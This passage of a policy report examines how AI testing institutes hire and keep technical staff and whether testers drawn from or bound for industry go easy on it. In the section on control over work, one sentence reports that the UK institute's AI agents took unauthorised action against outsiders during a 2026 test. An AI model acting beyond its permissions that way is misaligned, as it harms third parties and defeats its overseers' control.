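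These exceptions can be slow. LawAI, a non-profit that advises agencies, estimates that IPA loans take three to six months to arrange on average, and sometimes a year, and that Schedule A hiring probably takes about as long. That is no faster than the 101-day average for ordinary hiring, although the 101 days is measured rather than estimated. OPM could authorise a new Schedule A category for AI without going to Congress, and LawAI thinks the "critical hiring need" clause might allow hiring within days or a couple of weeks in a crisis. Managers would need to know about the clause to use it, and in 2024 about a quarter of federal hiring managers were unaware of the flexibilities they already had, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

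### Letting specialists do the screening

Some of the delay comes from poor screening, which agencies can fix without a legal exception. In 2019, OPM and the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, tested "subject matter expert qualification assessments", or SME-QA. People who did the job themselves wrote the criteria, read the résumés and interviewed applicants by phone. Human resources staff applied veterans' preference only to those who passed.

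The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) compares two pilots for hiring IT specialists with the usual process. At the Department of the Interior, the usual process had found 95 per cent of applicants qualified, but managers picked none of the 73 people on the resulting list. In the pilot, only 11 per cent qualified, and managers picked 13 of the 25 people listed. At the Department of Health and Human Services, managers had picked 3 of 124 people under the usual process and picked 7 of 36 in the pilot. Managers in the pilots made their first selections within 11 to 16 days of getting the list, against a government average of 37.

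This evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a controlled trial. Interior's baseline was a single earlier competition, and agencies had to commit staff and vacancies to take part, so they were probably keener than most. Still, going from no selections to 13 is a large change, and the explanation is plausible.

The first pilots took 2.5 and 3.5 months just to get from advertisement to shortlist. Later pilots used software for reviewing résumés and booking interviews, and cut this to five and a half weeks, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Results*. Over 17 competitions, the specialists passed 933 of 6,450 applicants, managers selected 406, and 274 accepted offers. In one competition for 62 data scientist vacancies, managers selected 105 people but only 50 accepted, so good screening did not fill every post.

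The times that governments and researchers have published cover different parts of the process:

| Process | Time | From and to |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry norm | About 1 week | Application to first day |
| SME-QA, later pilots | 5.5 weeks | Advertisement to shortlist |
| Federal target since 2025 | Under 80 days | Whole process |
| Federal average, 2024 | 101 days | Request to hire to first day |
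| IPA loan | 3 to 6 months | First paperwork to first day |

SME-QA also takes a lot of specialists' time. An average competition took eight specialists 57.5 hours each, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots*. A small testing institute would have to take those 460 hours, about twelve weeks of one person's work, away from its tests. To limit the load, both pilot agencies closed their advertisements on the day they reached 100 applicants, which took two days. The Digital Service conceded that this favoured applicants who were fastest or had advance notice over the best qualified.

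### The AI hiring surge and Tech Force

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a "surge" of AI talent into government, and that December the Office of Personnel Management began letting agencies use direct hire for AI posts. A year after the order, agencies had recruited more than 250 AI specialists, according to the White House.

The next administration could easily dismiss many of the surge's recruits when it cut the workforce, because federal employees have few protections during their first year or two. NIST lost 73 probationary staff on one day in March 2025. Of these, 42 had been hired under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that expanded NIST's power to recruit technical experts, according to Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025). It is unclear how many of the surge's recruits lost their jobs across government.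 Agencies that soon lost their new staff got little lasting benefit from hiring them quickly, and people weighing a federal offer today will remember the dismissals.

Nine months later the same administration launched the US Tech Force, which recruits early-career technologists. About 500 of the 1,000 it wanted for its first cohort had started work by mid-November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM says it will reach the goal.

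The programme was slow to get people started after hiring them. In May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only ten had started work. By June about 60 had. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding was slow even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. Another official, who runs the government's cloud security programme, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and spent time on administrative leave because of the post.

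Hiring five hundred engineers in eleven months is fast for the federal government, but a testing institute could use only some of them, because it mostly needs people who have spent years building AI agents or breaking into networks. OPM's wider policy also leans towards junior staff. Its August guidance told agencies to put technology at the centre of recruiting and set a goal that at least a third of external hires be early in their careers, according to Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*.

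### Security clearance and nationality

A tester who needs classified information also needs a clearance. LawAI found that a Secret clearance in the United States typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators interview the applicant's family, friends, colleagues and neighbours. Past drug use can count against applicants, which is a problem when recruiting from San Francisco, and some agencies are much stricter about it than others. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict what its holder can see so heavily that it is of little use.

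Citizenship requirements are a harder barrier because adding staff won't remove them. Only US citizens can hold most competitive federal jobs or get a full security clearance. Yet 59 per cent of people who earned AI-related doctorates at American universities in 2022 were not citizens, according to a White House count that LawAI cites. One Schedule A clause lets agencies hire noncitizens when no qualified citizen is available, but those hires would still have trouble getting access to classified information.

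Britain is more open to foreign specialists. The AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for its technical jobs and sponsors visas, while its non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules. Not every role requires vetting, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California on a 24-month contract will therefore usually qualify for Security Clearance, the middle level, only at about the time the contract ends. The institute can employ that person to build tests or elicit a model's abilities, but for work that draws on secret intelligence it needs staff who have lived in the UK longer.

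Governments could do some of this vetting before they need the expert. LawAI recommends a reserve corps of outside experts who already hold clearances. A testing institute could do something similar on a small scale by starting to vet promising candidates early.

### Speed against open competition

The slow procedures exist partly to prevent patronage. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, American federal jobs went largely to political supporters and people with connections. Open competition curbs this and also gives a chance to good candidates whom nobody in the agency has heard of, which matters especially for AI testing. An institute that recruits quickly will tend to recruit through its staff's contacts. If many of those staff came from three or four companies, the new hires may too, and they may share the same assumptions about what is dangerous.

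But the competitions that agencies run often fall well short of this ideal. Letting applicants grade themselves favours those who exaggerate. A competition that closes after two days favours people with inside knowledge, and one that lasts three months favours people with no other offers. Formal competitions don't keep politics out either. The 2025 hiring plan added essay questions to most federal job advertisements, including one on how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders. A manager could use the answers to reward loyalty, which the 1883 law was meant to stop.

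For a small technical body, the British exception seems better than a slow competition. Candidates still have to pass a demanding technical test, an outside regulator sets the conditions, and the public can see who got the senior and best-paid jobs, though not who never had a chance to apply. The institute could largely fix that gap by advertising every post for at least a week and publishing the number of applicants, which would take little time. American exceptions depend more on who employs the candidate and how many days they will work, neither of which is much evidence of whether the person can test a model.

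The 24-month limit is a sensible safeguard against using exceptions to fill permanent jobs with favourites. But the institute may lose an engineer it worked hard to hire, soon after that person has learned how its tests work.

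## What keeps technical staff in government once they are hired?

Most American civil servants stay for a long time. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) followed 3.5 million federal employees outside the Defense Department from 1988 to 2011. In an average year, 6.2 per cent of them left. Among staff in grades 13 to 15, the top of the ordinary pay scale, only 4.4 per cent did, which implies a stay of very roughly 23 years. By comparison, the UK institute appoints many of its senior engineers for two years.

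People leave technical jobs in government because they get a better offer, see no prospect of promotion, reach the end of a contract, lose support when the government changes, have their work blocked, or have too little say in how to do it. An institute that is losing staff needs to know which of these reasons apply, because the remedies differ widely and a pay rise, for example, won't keep an engineer whose contract has expired.

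### Outside offers and promotion

Outside job opportunities had only a modest effect on whether federal staff left. Bolton and colleagues used local unemployment to measure how easily someone could find other work. Where unemployment was five percentage points lower, the yearly chance of leaving was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher for most groups, but no higher for staff in grades 13 to 15. This is weak evidence about AI specialists. The researchers compared people within the same occupation, so their results don't capture the effect of any lasting gap between public and private pay in that occupation, which is what a machine-learning engineer would care about most. The SEC's loss of staff before its 2002 pay reform is probably a closer parallel.

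The prospect of promotion also seems to keep officials in government. In a new president's first year, when more senior posts than usual become vacant, officials in grade 15 were 1.1 percentage points less likely to leave than in other years. Grade 15 is one step below the Senior Executive Service, the 7,000 or so top career managers, and Bolton and colleagues suspect that these officials were waiting to compete for the vacancies. That explanation is plausible, but the personnel records don't show motives.

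Engineers who don't want to manage people often have no promotion to wait for. The UK institute's five technical levels give them some room to rise, but someone earning £135,000 at Level 6 can be promoted only once more, for another £10,000.

### When the government changes

A senior official's job can get much worse when a new president takes office. Appointees who distrust the last administration's staff may cut them out of decisions or reverse policies they spent years on. Bolton and colleagues found that 9.3 per cent of career senior executives left in a president's first year, compared with 7.7 per cent in other years, a difference of about 110 departures.

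The effect was larger when several pressures coincided. The study used expert ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative, and measured a president's interest in each agency's subject by its share of the State of the Union address. It estimated that about 20 per cent of senior executives would leave over three years if the president stayed the same, the agency suited the president's politics and its subject got a lot of attention. The estimate rose to about 26 per cent if a new president's politics clashed with the agency's and its subject got little attention. Low priority alone accounted for 1.9 percentage points of that increase, so senior staff seem to stay longer when the head of government cares about their subject.

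Elections had little effect on turnover below the top ranks. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, used federal records from 1997 to 2019 and found virtually no political cycles in the civil service as a whole. Both studies could miss people who leave early. Lewis and Limbocker point out that some executives may foresee a conflict and leave before the new president takes office, so they wouldn't be counted as leaving in the first year. Still, this evidence suggests that a testing institute might lose its director after an ordinary election, but very few of its engineers.

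Departures were unusually high during the 2025 change of government. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 348,219 people left federal employment that year, 80.8 per cent more than in 2024, while new hires fell by 55.6 per cent to 116,912, about one for every three departures. Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reported that the leavers included over 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications staff. By February 2026, the six agencies that had lost the most IT managers were all advertising IT jobs.

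NIST, the standards agency where the US centre began, shrank by 17 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the federal civilian workforce as a whole (Zhang, 2026, *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*). Over 700 people left NIST, and only about 80 of them took the government's offer of several months' pay in return for resigning. A court later ruled the mass firing of probationary staff illegal, but did not order agencies to take many of them back.

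Technologists are especially easy to drive out because, as Moynihan notes in *Government can't attract tech talent while Trump is pushing them out*, engineers, designers and product managers can take their skills to private employers. General pressure on staff therefore tends to remove the people with the best alternatives first, and for an AI testing body those are likely to be the ones it found hardest to recruit. Lee argues that even government shutdowns, which are temporary and followed by back pay, may hasten the exit of marketable mid-career and senior staff.

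### What departures do to the work

Some turnover is healthy, so losing staff may not make a public service worse. The best evidence on this comes from Brazilian schools, where mayors have a great deal of control over staffing. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. The results of such close elections are nearly a matter of chance, so later differences between the two groups of towns should come from the change of party.

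Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower a year after a new party took over the mayor's office. That drop is about a third the size of the effect of a successful reform such as smaller classes. In a 2018 draft, Akhtari and colleagues also reported that the share of head teachers replaced rose by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers by 11. Schools in the same towns but outside the mayor's control had no extra staff turnover and no fall in scores, which rules out a local recession or crime wave as the cause. The new mayors also didn't spend less on education.

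The replacement heads had somewhat less experience and the replacement teachers somewhat less education, but this explained only part of the fall in scores. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer meetings and less collaboration. A testing institute could suffer in the same way even if every replacement were as good as the person who left, because building a cyber range or checking a long transcript depends on people who know how their colleagues work.

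The result may not hold everywhere. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian findings but found no effect on test scores when applying the same method to Chile. Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, argues that outgoing governments also disrupt staffing by reshuffling staff after they lose an election, which does some harm to services.

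### Control over the work

In Nigeria, public project completion was higher in organisations that gave officials more autonomy and lower in those that relied more on incentives and monitoring. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, surveyed management in the organisations responsible for 4,700 projects and used independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project had been completed.

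In a working-paper version, an increase of one standard deviation in autonomy was associated with an 18 per cent higher completion rate, and the same increase in incentives and monitoring with a 14 per cent lower one. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average organisation and one in the top sixth. Rasul (2017) describes a similar pattern in Ghana's civil service and suggests that reforms built around stronger incentives could backfire, especially where tasks are complex.

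These findings are correlations. Managers may monitor staff more closely because projects are already going badly, and competent officials may earn more autonomy. The Nigerian study also measured finished projects, not resignations, so it is evidence that autonomy helps staff get work done but only indirect evidence that it helps keep them.

A testing institute can't loosen every control. During a test in 2026, the UK institute's own AI agents took unauthorised action against outsiders, so such tests need supervision. It makes more sense to let staff choose which risks they study and how they design tests, while keeping strict rules for containing models and protecting secrets.

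People leave more visibly when their work is blocked or diverted. In February 2025, 21 members of the US Digital Service, by then controlled by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, resigned together for reasons unrelated to salary. They wrote in a joint letter, quoted in a Newsday commentary, "We will not use our skills as technologists to compromise core government systems". They also said that they had been interrogated about their political loyalties.

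### What technologists say about staying

18F (2016), a digital team inside the US government, asked 100 of its staff why they had joined, and they cited the mission, the chance to make a difference, and their colleagues. One said, "I'm staying because I have found my people." The answers are believable, but 18F published them on its own blog, where they also served as recruitment material, and it asked only current staff.

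Surveys of the wider profession have a similar weakness. The Beeck Center's *Public Interest Technology Workforce Survey Findings* (2021) had 196 respondents from government, companies and non-profits. About 72 per cent were working in the field and 8 per cent, about 16 people, had left it. A group that small, from various jobs in several sectors, can't show why engineers leave government.

Testing staff may also leave because the work frightens them, a reason that is rare elsewhere in the civil service. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several employees of the UK institute had taken leave because of mental strain, according to a Korean newspaper article, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026). Several out of more than a hundred technical staff may be no more than in any demanding office. But people who spend their days finding out what a dangerous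 model can do, and can't discuss much of it at home, plausibly need more support than most.

### Fixed terms and the DARPA model

Some agencies deliberately limit how long their staff stay. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, employs around 100 programme managers, usually for three to five years. Their identity badges carry an expiry date. A manager typically arrives with an idea, persuades the agency's leaders to fund it, and chooses teams in universities and companies to do the research. The manager sets milestones and can stop paying teams that miss them.

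Limited terms suit DARPA programme managers well. Managers with four years to get results don't want to waste one. A professor can take the post without giving up an academic career, and doesn't need a promotion ladder. New managers have no reputation tied to their predecessors' programmes, so they find it easier to close the failures. Because DARPA has no laboratories of its own, most of the technical knowledge stays with the researchers it funds when a manager leaves. The agency has worked this way for decades with a good record, but nobody has run the same agency with permanent staff, so it is unclear how much the limited terms contributed.

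When people leave a testing institute, much of what they know goes with them. Someone has to remember why the builders of a cyber range switched off a security feature, which prompts got the best out of last year's models, and which surprising result came from a scoring error. Otherwise, staff can't reliably tell whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one or whether the test has changed. Good records help, but engineers rarely write down everything they tried.

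Short terms may also help in testing, because an engineer who left a frontier company three years ago may know less about current models than one who left last month. A mixture seems best, with fixed terms for researchers who bring knowledge of a new risk and permanent posts for the people who maintain the institute's ranges and test records or negotiate with developers. Under British rules, someone appointed by exception normally has to win an open competition to become permanent, so the institute would need to start one well before the two years are up.

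Putting all staff on fixed terms is risky because it makes an agency dependent on constant hiring. 18F hired people for two years, with the option of two more. During President Trump's first term it stopped recruiting, and within 18 months it had less than half its former staff, according to Free Government Information's *Government Tech Agency 18F in Decline*. Most of those who left, many of them senior, probably did so by choice. But virtually all the others would reach the end of their contracts before Trump's term ended, and no recruits were coming in to replace them. The government shut 18F down in 2025. The US Tech Force also hires for two years, as MeriTalk reported, so most of the engineers who started in 2026 will be due to leave in 2028, a presidential election year.

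### How many posts stand empty

A post goes through a simple cycle. Someone holds it for a while, leaves, and the post stays empty until a successor starts. The share of time it stands empty is

refill time ÷ (refill time + stay)

Each post goes through a cycle of being empty and then filled. With many posts at different points in that cycle, the fraction empty on any given day is the same as the fraction of the cycle that a post spends empty. The number of people to hire each year is the number of posts divided by the length of that cycle in years.

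Suppose an institute has 100 technical posts, people stay two years on average, and refilling a post takes six months. Each post is then filled and vacated over a cycle of two and a half years, so 20 per cent of posts are empty (0.5 ÷ 2.5) and the institute must hire 40 people a year (100 ÷ 2.5). The table shows what happens if it hires faster, keeps people longer, or does both. The last column counts only posts held by someone who has been there at least six months, assuming everyone stays at least that long.

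| Average stay | Time to refill | Posts empty | Hires a year | Posts held by someone past six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 months | 20% | 40 | 60 |
| 2 years | 1 month | 4% | 48 | 72 |
| 4 years | 6 months | 11% | 22 | 78 |
| 4 years | 1 month | 2% | 24 | 86 |

Faster hiring leaves 4 per cent of posts empty, compared with 11 per cent if staff stay twice as long. But it also raises the number of recruits from 40 a year to 48, because posts filled sooner also fall vacant sooner. They all need interviewing, vetting and training, mostly by people who would otherwise be testing models.

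Doubling the stay overtakes faster hiring if recruits take long enough to learn the job. If they contribute nothing for their first six months, doubling the stay gives the institute 78 useful people, compared with 72 from faster hiring. The two options break even when learning takes a little over three months, or about six and a half months if recruits are half as productive as their colleagues while they learn. Learning to build tests for frontier models properly probably takes longer than that, though an engineer who did similar work at an AI company might need only weeks.

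Slow hiring leaves few posts empty in most of government because staff stay so long. If filling a post takes 101 days, the federal average, and staff stay 23 years, only about 1 per cent of posts are empty at any time. If staff stay two years, 12 per cent are empty. An institute that combines a start-up's short contracts with a ministry's hiring procedures will therefore have a much larger share of its posts empty than most of government does.

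The calculation assumes that the institute stays the same size and starts looking for a successor only when someone leaves. With fixed terms, the institute knows the leaving date from the first day, so it can start recruiting six months ahead and avoid a gap. When someone resigns, it has only the notice period to find a successor.

### What the institutes offer instead of money

On its careers page, the AI Security Institute promises pre-release access to several frontier models, "ample compute", and chances to publish and work with outside researchers. It also offers freedom to pursue research "without product pressure", which companies with products to launch may find hard to match. At least the chance to publish is real, since the institute's research on how AI models persuade people appeared in the journal Science.

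Early access to new models is the institute's most distinctive offer to staff, but also its least secure, because it depends on the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that both firms might not submit new models for testing, and that Anthropic had already declined once that month. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra in November for the four days before its launch, but OpenAI's own staff can work with such a model for much longer. Early access and the institute's computing power are therefore a strong attraction for an academic who would otherwise have neither, but not for someone who could instead join the company that built the model.

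The AI Security Institute's technical staff has roughly tripled since May 2024, but that growth doesn't show how long people stay, because an institute can expand quickly while losing many of its staff. Its careers page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director on how motivating the work is, and in October 2026 the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the research director's job.

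The institute doesn't appear to publish how many people leave each year. Without revealing anything sensitive, it could report the number of leavers, their length of service, and whether they resigned or reached the end of a contract. Together with acceptance rates for its job offers, those figures would show whether early access and freedom to publish keep staff or only attract them, and how many engineers left because nobody had arranged for them to stay.

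## Do officials who come from industry, or hope to join it, go easy on it?

An engineer who leaves OpenAI for a two-year post at a testing institute may spend the first year examining OpenAI's models and part of the second looking for a job at another company whose models the institute tests. The engineer could go easy on OpenAI out of loyalty and on the other company in the hope of being hired.

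Researchers have looked for this leniency among patent examiners, credit analysts, securities lawyers and bank supervisors. They found it in some jobs and nearly the opposite in others. No published study seems to cover AI testers, so the answer for them depends largely on which of these jobs theirs resembles.

### Why an official might be softer, or tougher

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking hypothesis. It doesn't require an explicit bargain, since officials may go easy on a company just because they know it is hiring.

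The opposite prediction is that officials who hope to join industry will be tougher on it. If companies want to hire people who understand the rules and can handle hard cases, an official gets a better job by mastering the subject and winning cases that the industry notices. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls this the human capital hypothesis. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) discusses a less flattering variant, "regulatory schooling", in which officials may favour complicated rules because complexity makes their expertise more valuable.

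Predictions about people who arrive from industry also conflict. They may sympathise with their old colleagues, or they may know where companies tend to hide problems. They may also have learned the industry's methods so well that they overlook the same things it does, which would be hard to distinguish from sympathy in the data.

### Patent examiners and credit analysts

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many later join the law firms that file the applications, where they earn much more. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) analyses decisions on about a million applications from 2001 to 2015. The office allocates applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't choose easy applications from a firm they like.

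Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them than to others. The lower figure comes from comparing how the same examiner treated different firms, after allowing for each firm's usual success rate, so neither generous examiners nor unusually good firms can explain it. Grant rates were also 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for firms that never hired the examiner but were in the same ZIP code as the firm that did, as one would expect if examiners were lenient with any firm they might want to work for.

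An examiner might instead join a firm because its applications were impressive, without having favoured it. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this by looking at where examiners had studied. Examiners who later left for law firms were more likely to end up working near their old university, and they had been more generous to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions.

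Little prevented the examiners from going easy on a law firm. The law requires a supervisor to review every decision, but supervisors have their own cases and output targets, and mostly approve what they receive. The examiner's name is also on the cover sheet of each letter to the law firm, so the firm always knows who made the decision.

Credit-rating analysts work for private companies, but like officials, they judge firms that may later employ them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that, compared with other agencies' ratings, analysts who were about to change jobs had inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

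Another study of analysts found both favours and better work. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) linked the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt, which consists of loans that banks bundle and sell to investors. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy using the adjustments that a separate team at Moody's later made to ratings that had turned out wrong. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 5.5 percentage points, or 78 per cent, more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that underwrote such debt.

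The prospect of a bank job also seems to have made analysts more careful. Kempf measured how an analyst's accuracy changed when banks suddenly hired more or fewer people, and when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year left for banks. Both methods suggest that a rise of one standard deviation in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent. General optimism did not improve an analyst's job prospects, but analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank. They therefore had good reason to be accurate about every bank except the one they wanted to join.

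### Securities lawyers and bank supervisors

Some of the toughest trial lawyers at the SEC, the American stock market regulator, later went to work for the defence. deHaan and colleagues traced 336 SEC trial lawyers in 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

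SEC lawyers who left for private practice had won larger damages in cases where damages were at stake, but their cases were no different in how often they led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Those who joined firms specialising in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with joining a firm that did a typical amount of SEC work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These firms presumably hired the lawyers because they knew how a good SEC lawyer builds a case.

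The study did find some signs of favours. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when the lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or moved to firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss any company a lawyer chose not to pursue.

Bank supervisors also moved to the private sector more often when their agencies were strict. Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 online CVs of current and former staff at American bank regulators, and compared their moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. If officials earned industry jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left for industry in strict periods. The researchers call this evidence "naïve to some extent". Banks under pressure from a regulator need expert help, and the totals can't show whether they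 hired the strictest officials or the most lenient.

Banks and other financial firms seem to gain expertise when they hire former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined such hires from 2001 to 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired someone from an agency that regulated it, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of the average. There was no such fall when the new executive had no regulatory experience or came from an agency with no power over the firm. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lighter enforcement in the two years before and after a hire. Because they could see only public enforcement actions, they conclude that any favours were "not flagrant", so less visible favours remain possible.

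### Officials who hold down their own pay

All of these studies infer an official's ambitions from the job the official eventually took. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) identifies those ambitions while people are still in government. Federal employees whose salary passes a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, face a one-year limit on dealing with their old agency after they leave, so those who may want to work in industry have a reason to earn slightly less.

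Using records of 22 million federal employees, the researchers found an unusual number of salaries just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 per cent of staff in those agencies gave up pay to stay under it, by an average of $6,400. The 49 per cent is presumably a share of staff whose pay was approaching the threshold, since someone on $80,000 would have no reason to limit their pay.

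The 33 agencies also imposed fewer rules and less paperwork than other agencies. This is weak evidence of leniency, because agencies differ in many ways and some paperwork is unnecessary. The SEC provides a better test. Its staff were exempt from the limit until 2013, and salaries began to cluster below the threshold only in 2014. SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose job prospects outside government had just worsened, then increased their enforcement activity.

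This finding and the finding that SEC lawyers bound for private practice were tougher could both be true, though they seem to conflict. deHaan and colleagues studied how hard lawyers pushed after filing a case, when judges, journalists and rival law firms could watch them. Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured enforcement activity more broadly, and lawyers who wanted to go easy on industry could do so most safely by starting fewer cases. The two studies also cover different years, so this explanation is only a guess.

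### Loyalty to a former employer

Most research on the revolving door concerns moves from government to industry. The best study of moves in the other direction also looks at the SEC, where accountants check companies' published financial statements for errors. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) draws on the career histories of more than 250 of these accountants and over 19,000 reviews. Most of the accountants had worked for one of the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most American public companies. The study counts a reviewer as connected if their old firm audited the company under review.

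SEC review teams that included a connected reviewer flagged errors only 16 to 19 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other teams, according to *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business, part of the university where two of the researchers work. The connected reviewers also asked fewer questions and pushed less for corrections. An earlier draft of the study put the difference in detection at about 30 per cent, which is smaller than these figures imply, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

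Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, stresses that the effect appeared even though the reviewers had no financial incentive or continuing relationship with the auditor, and suspects that it is unconscious. Shared training might explain part of it, because someone who learned to audit at Deloitte may not think to question Deloitte's way of treating a transaction.

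The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. The SEC seems to know about the problem but acts on it only briefly. A reviewer's chance of handling a client of their old firm rose from 3 per cent in the first year to 25 per cent in the second.

deHaan and colleagues found no such effect among SEC trial lawyers. In a smaller sample, those who had come from private law firms got much the same results as those who had not. But the researchers compared lawyers by background, and did not examine whether each one was softer on their own former firm. Taken together, the two studies suggest that loyalty to a particular firm is a bigger problem than general sympathy with an industry.

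### Where favours appear

The studies of people on their way out fit a pattern, though with only a few occupations it is a rough one.

| Job | Who can check the decision | Who hires them | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | A busy supervisor who mostly approves it | Law firms whose applications they judge | More patents for future employers |
| Credit analyst | A separate team, but only later | Firms and banks whose debt they rate | Favours for the future employer, better work otherwise |
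| SEC trial lawyer | The court, the press and opposing lawyers | Law firms that defend companies | Mostly tougher enforcement |
| Bank supervisor | Severe actions leave a record | Banks and other private firms | More departures when enforcement is strict |

Officials do favours for industry when they have a lot of discretion, nobody checks the decision properly, and it affects a particular likely employer. They do fewer when their toughness is visible and others will pay for it. Miller and Curry (2026), who study federal prosecutors, quote Judge Rakoff's view that the "career-making benefits" of convicting a senior executive more than offset any pull from future employers. A patent examiner has no such famous win to put on a CV, since a well-judged refusal earns no credit outside the office.

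It also matters whether a tough decision hurts the official's possible future employer. The law firms that hired SEC lawyers earned fees by defending the kinds of companies those lawyers had charged, so tough enforcement helped their business. But patent examiners approved or rejected applications from the same firms that might hire them.

### What an AI tester could do for a future employer

By that measure, AI testers are closer to patent examiners, because the most likely private employer of someone who tests frontier models is a company that makes them. But an examiner who wanted to stay in Washington could choose among many law firms, while a tester who offends one frontier developer may have only two or three others to apply to. The developer's engineers also deal with a small group of testers, and probably learn which problems each one found.

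Finding jailbreaks leaves less room for favours than some other parts of the job, because a developer can confirm within minutes whether a jailbreak works. AI companies also pay for this skill, so an ambitious member of a red team should want to find as many jailbreaks as possible. These incentives resemble those of the SEC trial lawyers, as long as someone outside the company that built the model hears about the result.

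A test that finds nothing is much harder to check. Testers can report that a model could not complete an attack after either a thorough test or a slightly lazy one, and they may not even notice that they eased off. The connected SEC reviewers failed in much the same way, by asking fewer questions.

Testers also have a lot of discretion in interpreting results. When a word like "hardened" is open to dispute, as it was with the Zero Energy results, a tester who wanted to please a company could choose the milder reading and defend it honestly.

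It isn't always clear which findings a company would welcome, though. A finding that its model is extremely capable may bring restrictions, but it also advertises the model. A finding that its safeguards are weak is only embarrassing, so it is easier to predict how a lenient tester would err. A tester might also be harsher than usual on the rivals of a former or future employer, which none of these studies measured.

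Secrecy makes testers more likely to go easy on a developer they hope to work for. Outsiders can't compare a tester's private findings with the public report, and a tester whose best work is confidential can't show it to most other employers. The developer has seen that work, so its opinion of the tester matters more than anyone else's. Publishing detailed results helps an institute's staff build a reputation with universities, security firms and rival developers.

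Staff at the UK institute have less scope to favour companies than patent examiners do, because the institute can't block a release. They also work in teams, so a lenient individual would have to get a soft judgement past colleagues. The European AI Office can impose fines, so a lenient official there could save a company a great deal of money.

### How much movement there is

Nobody seems to have published how many people move between AI companies and testing institutes. AISI doesn't say how many of its staff came from AI companies, and doesn't appear to report where they go when they leave.

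Researchers can count moves between government and industry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes how Asaf Eckstein and two students studied the 6,430 directors and executives of America's 500 largest listed companies. They found that 495 had worked in government, and over a third of those had joined their company within two years of leaving it. Only 128 had stayed in the sector where they worked as officials, which is the kind of move that would be troubling for an AI tester.

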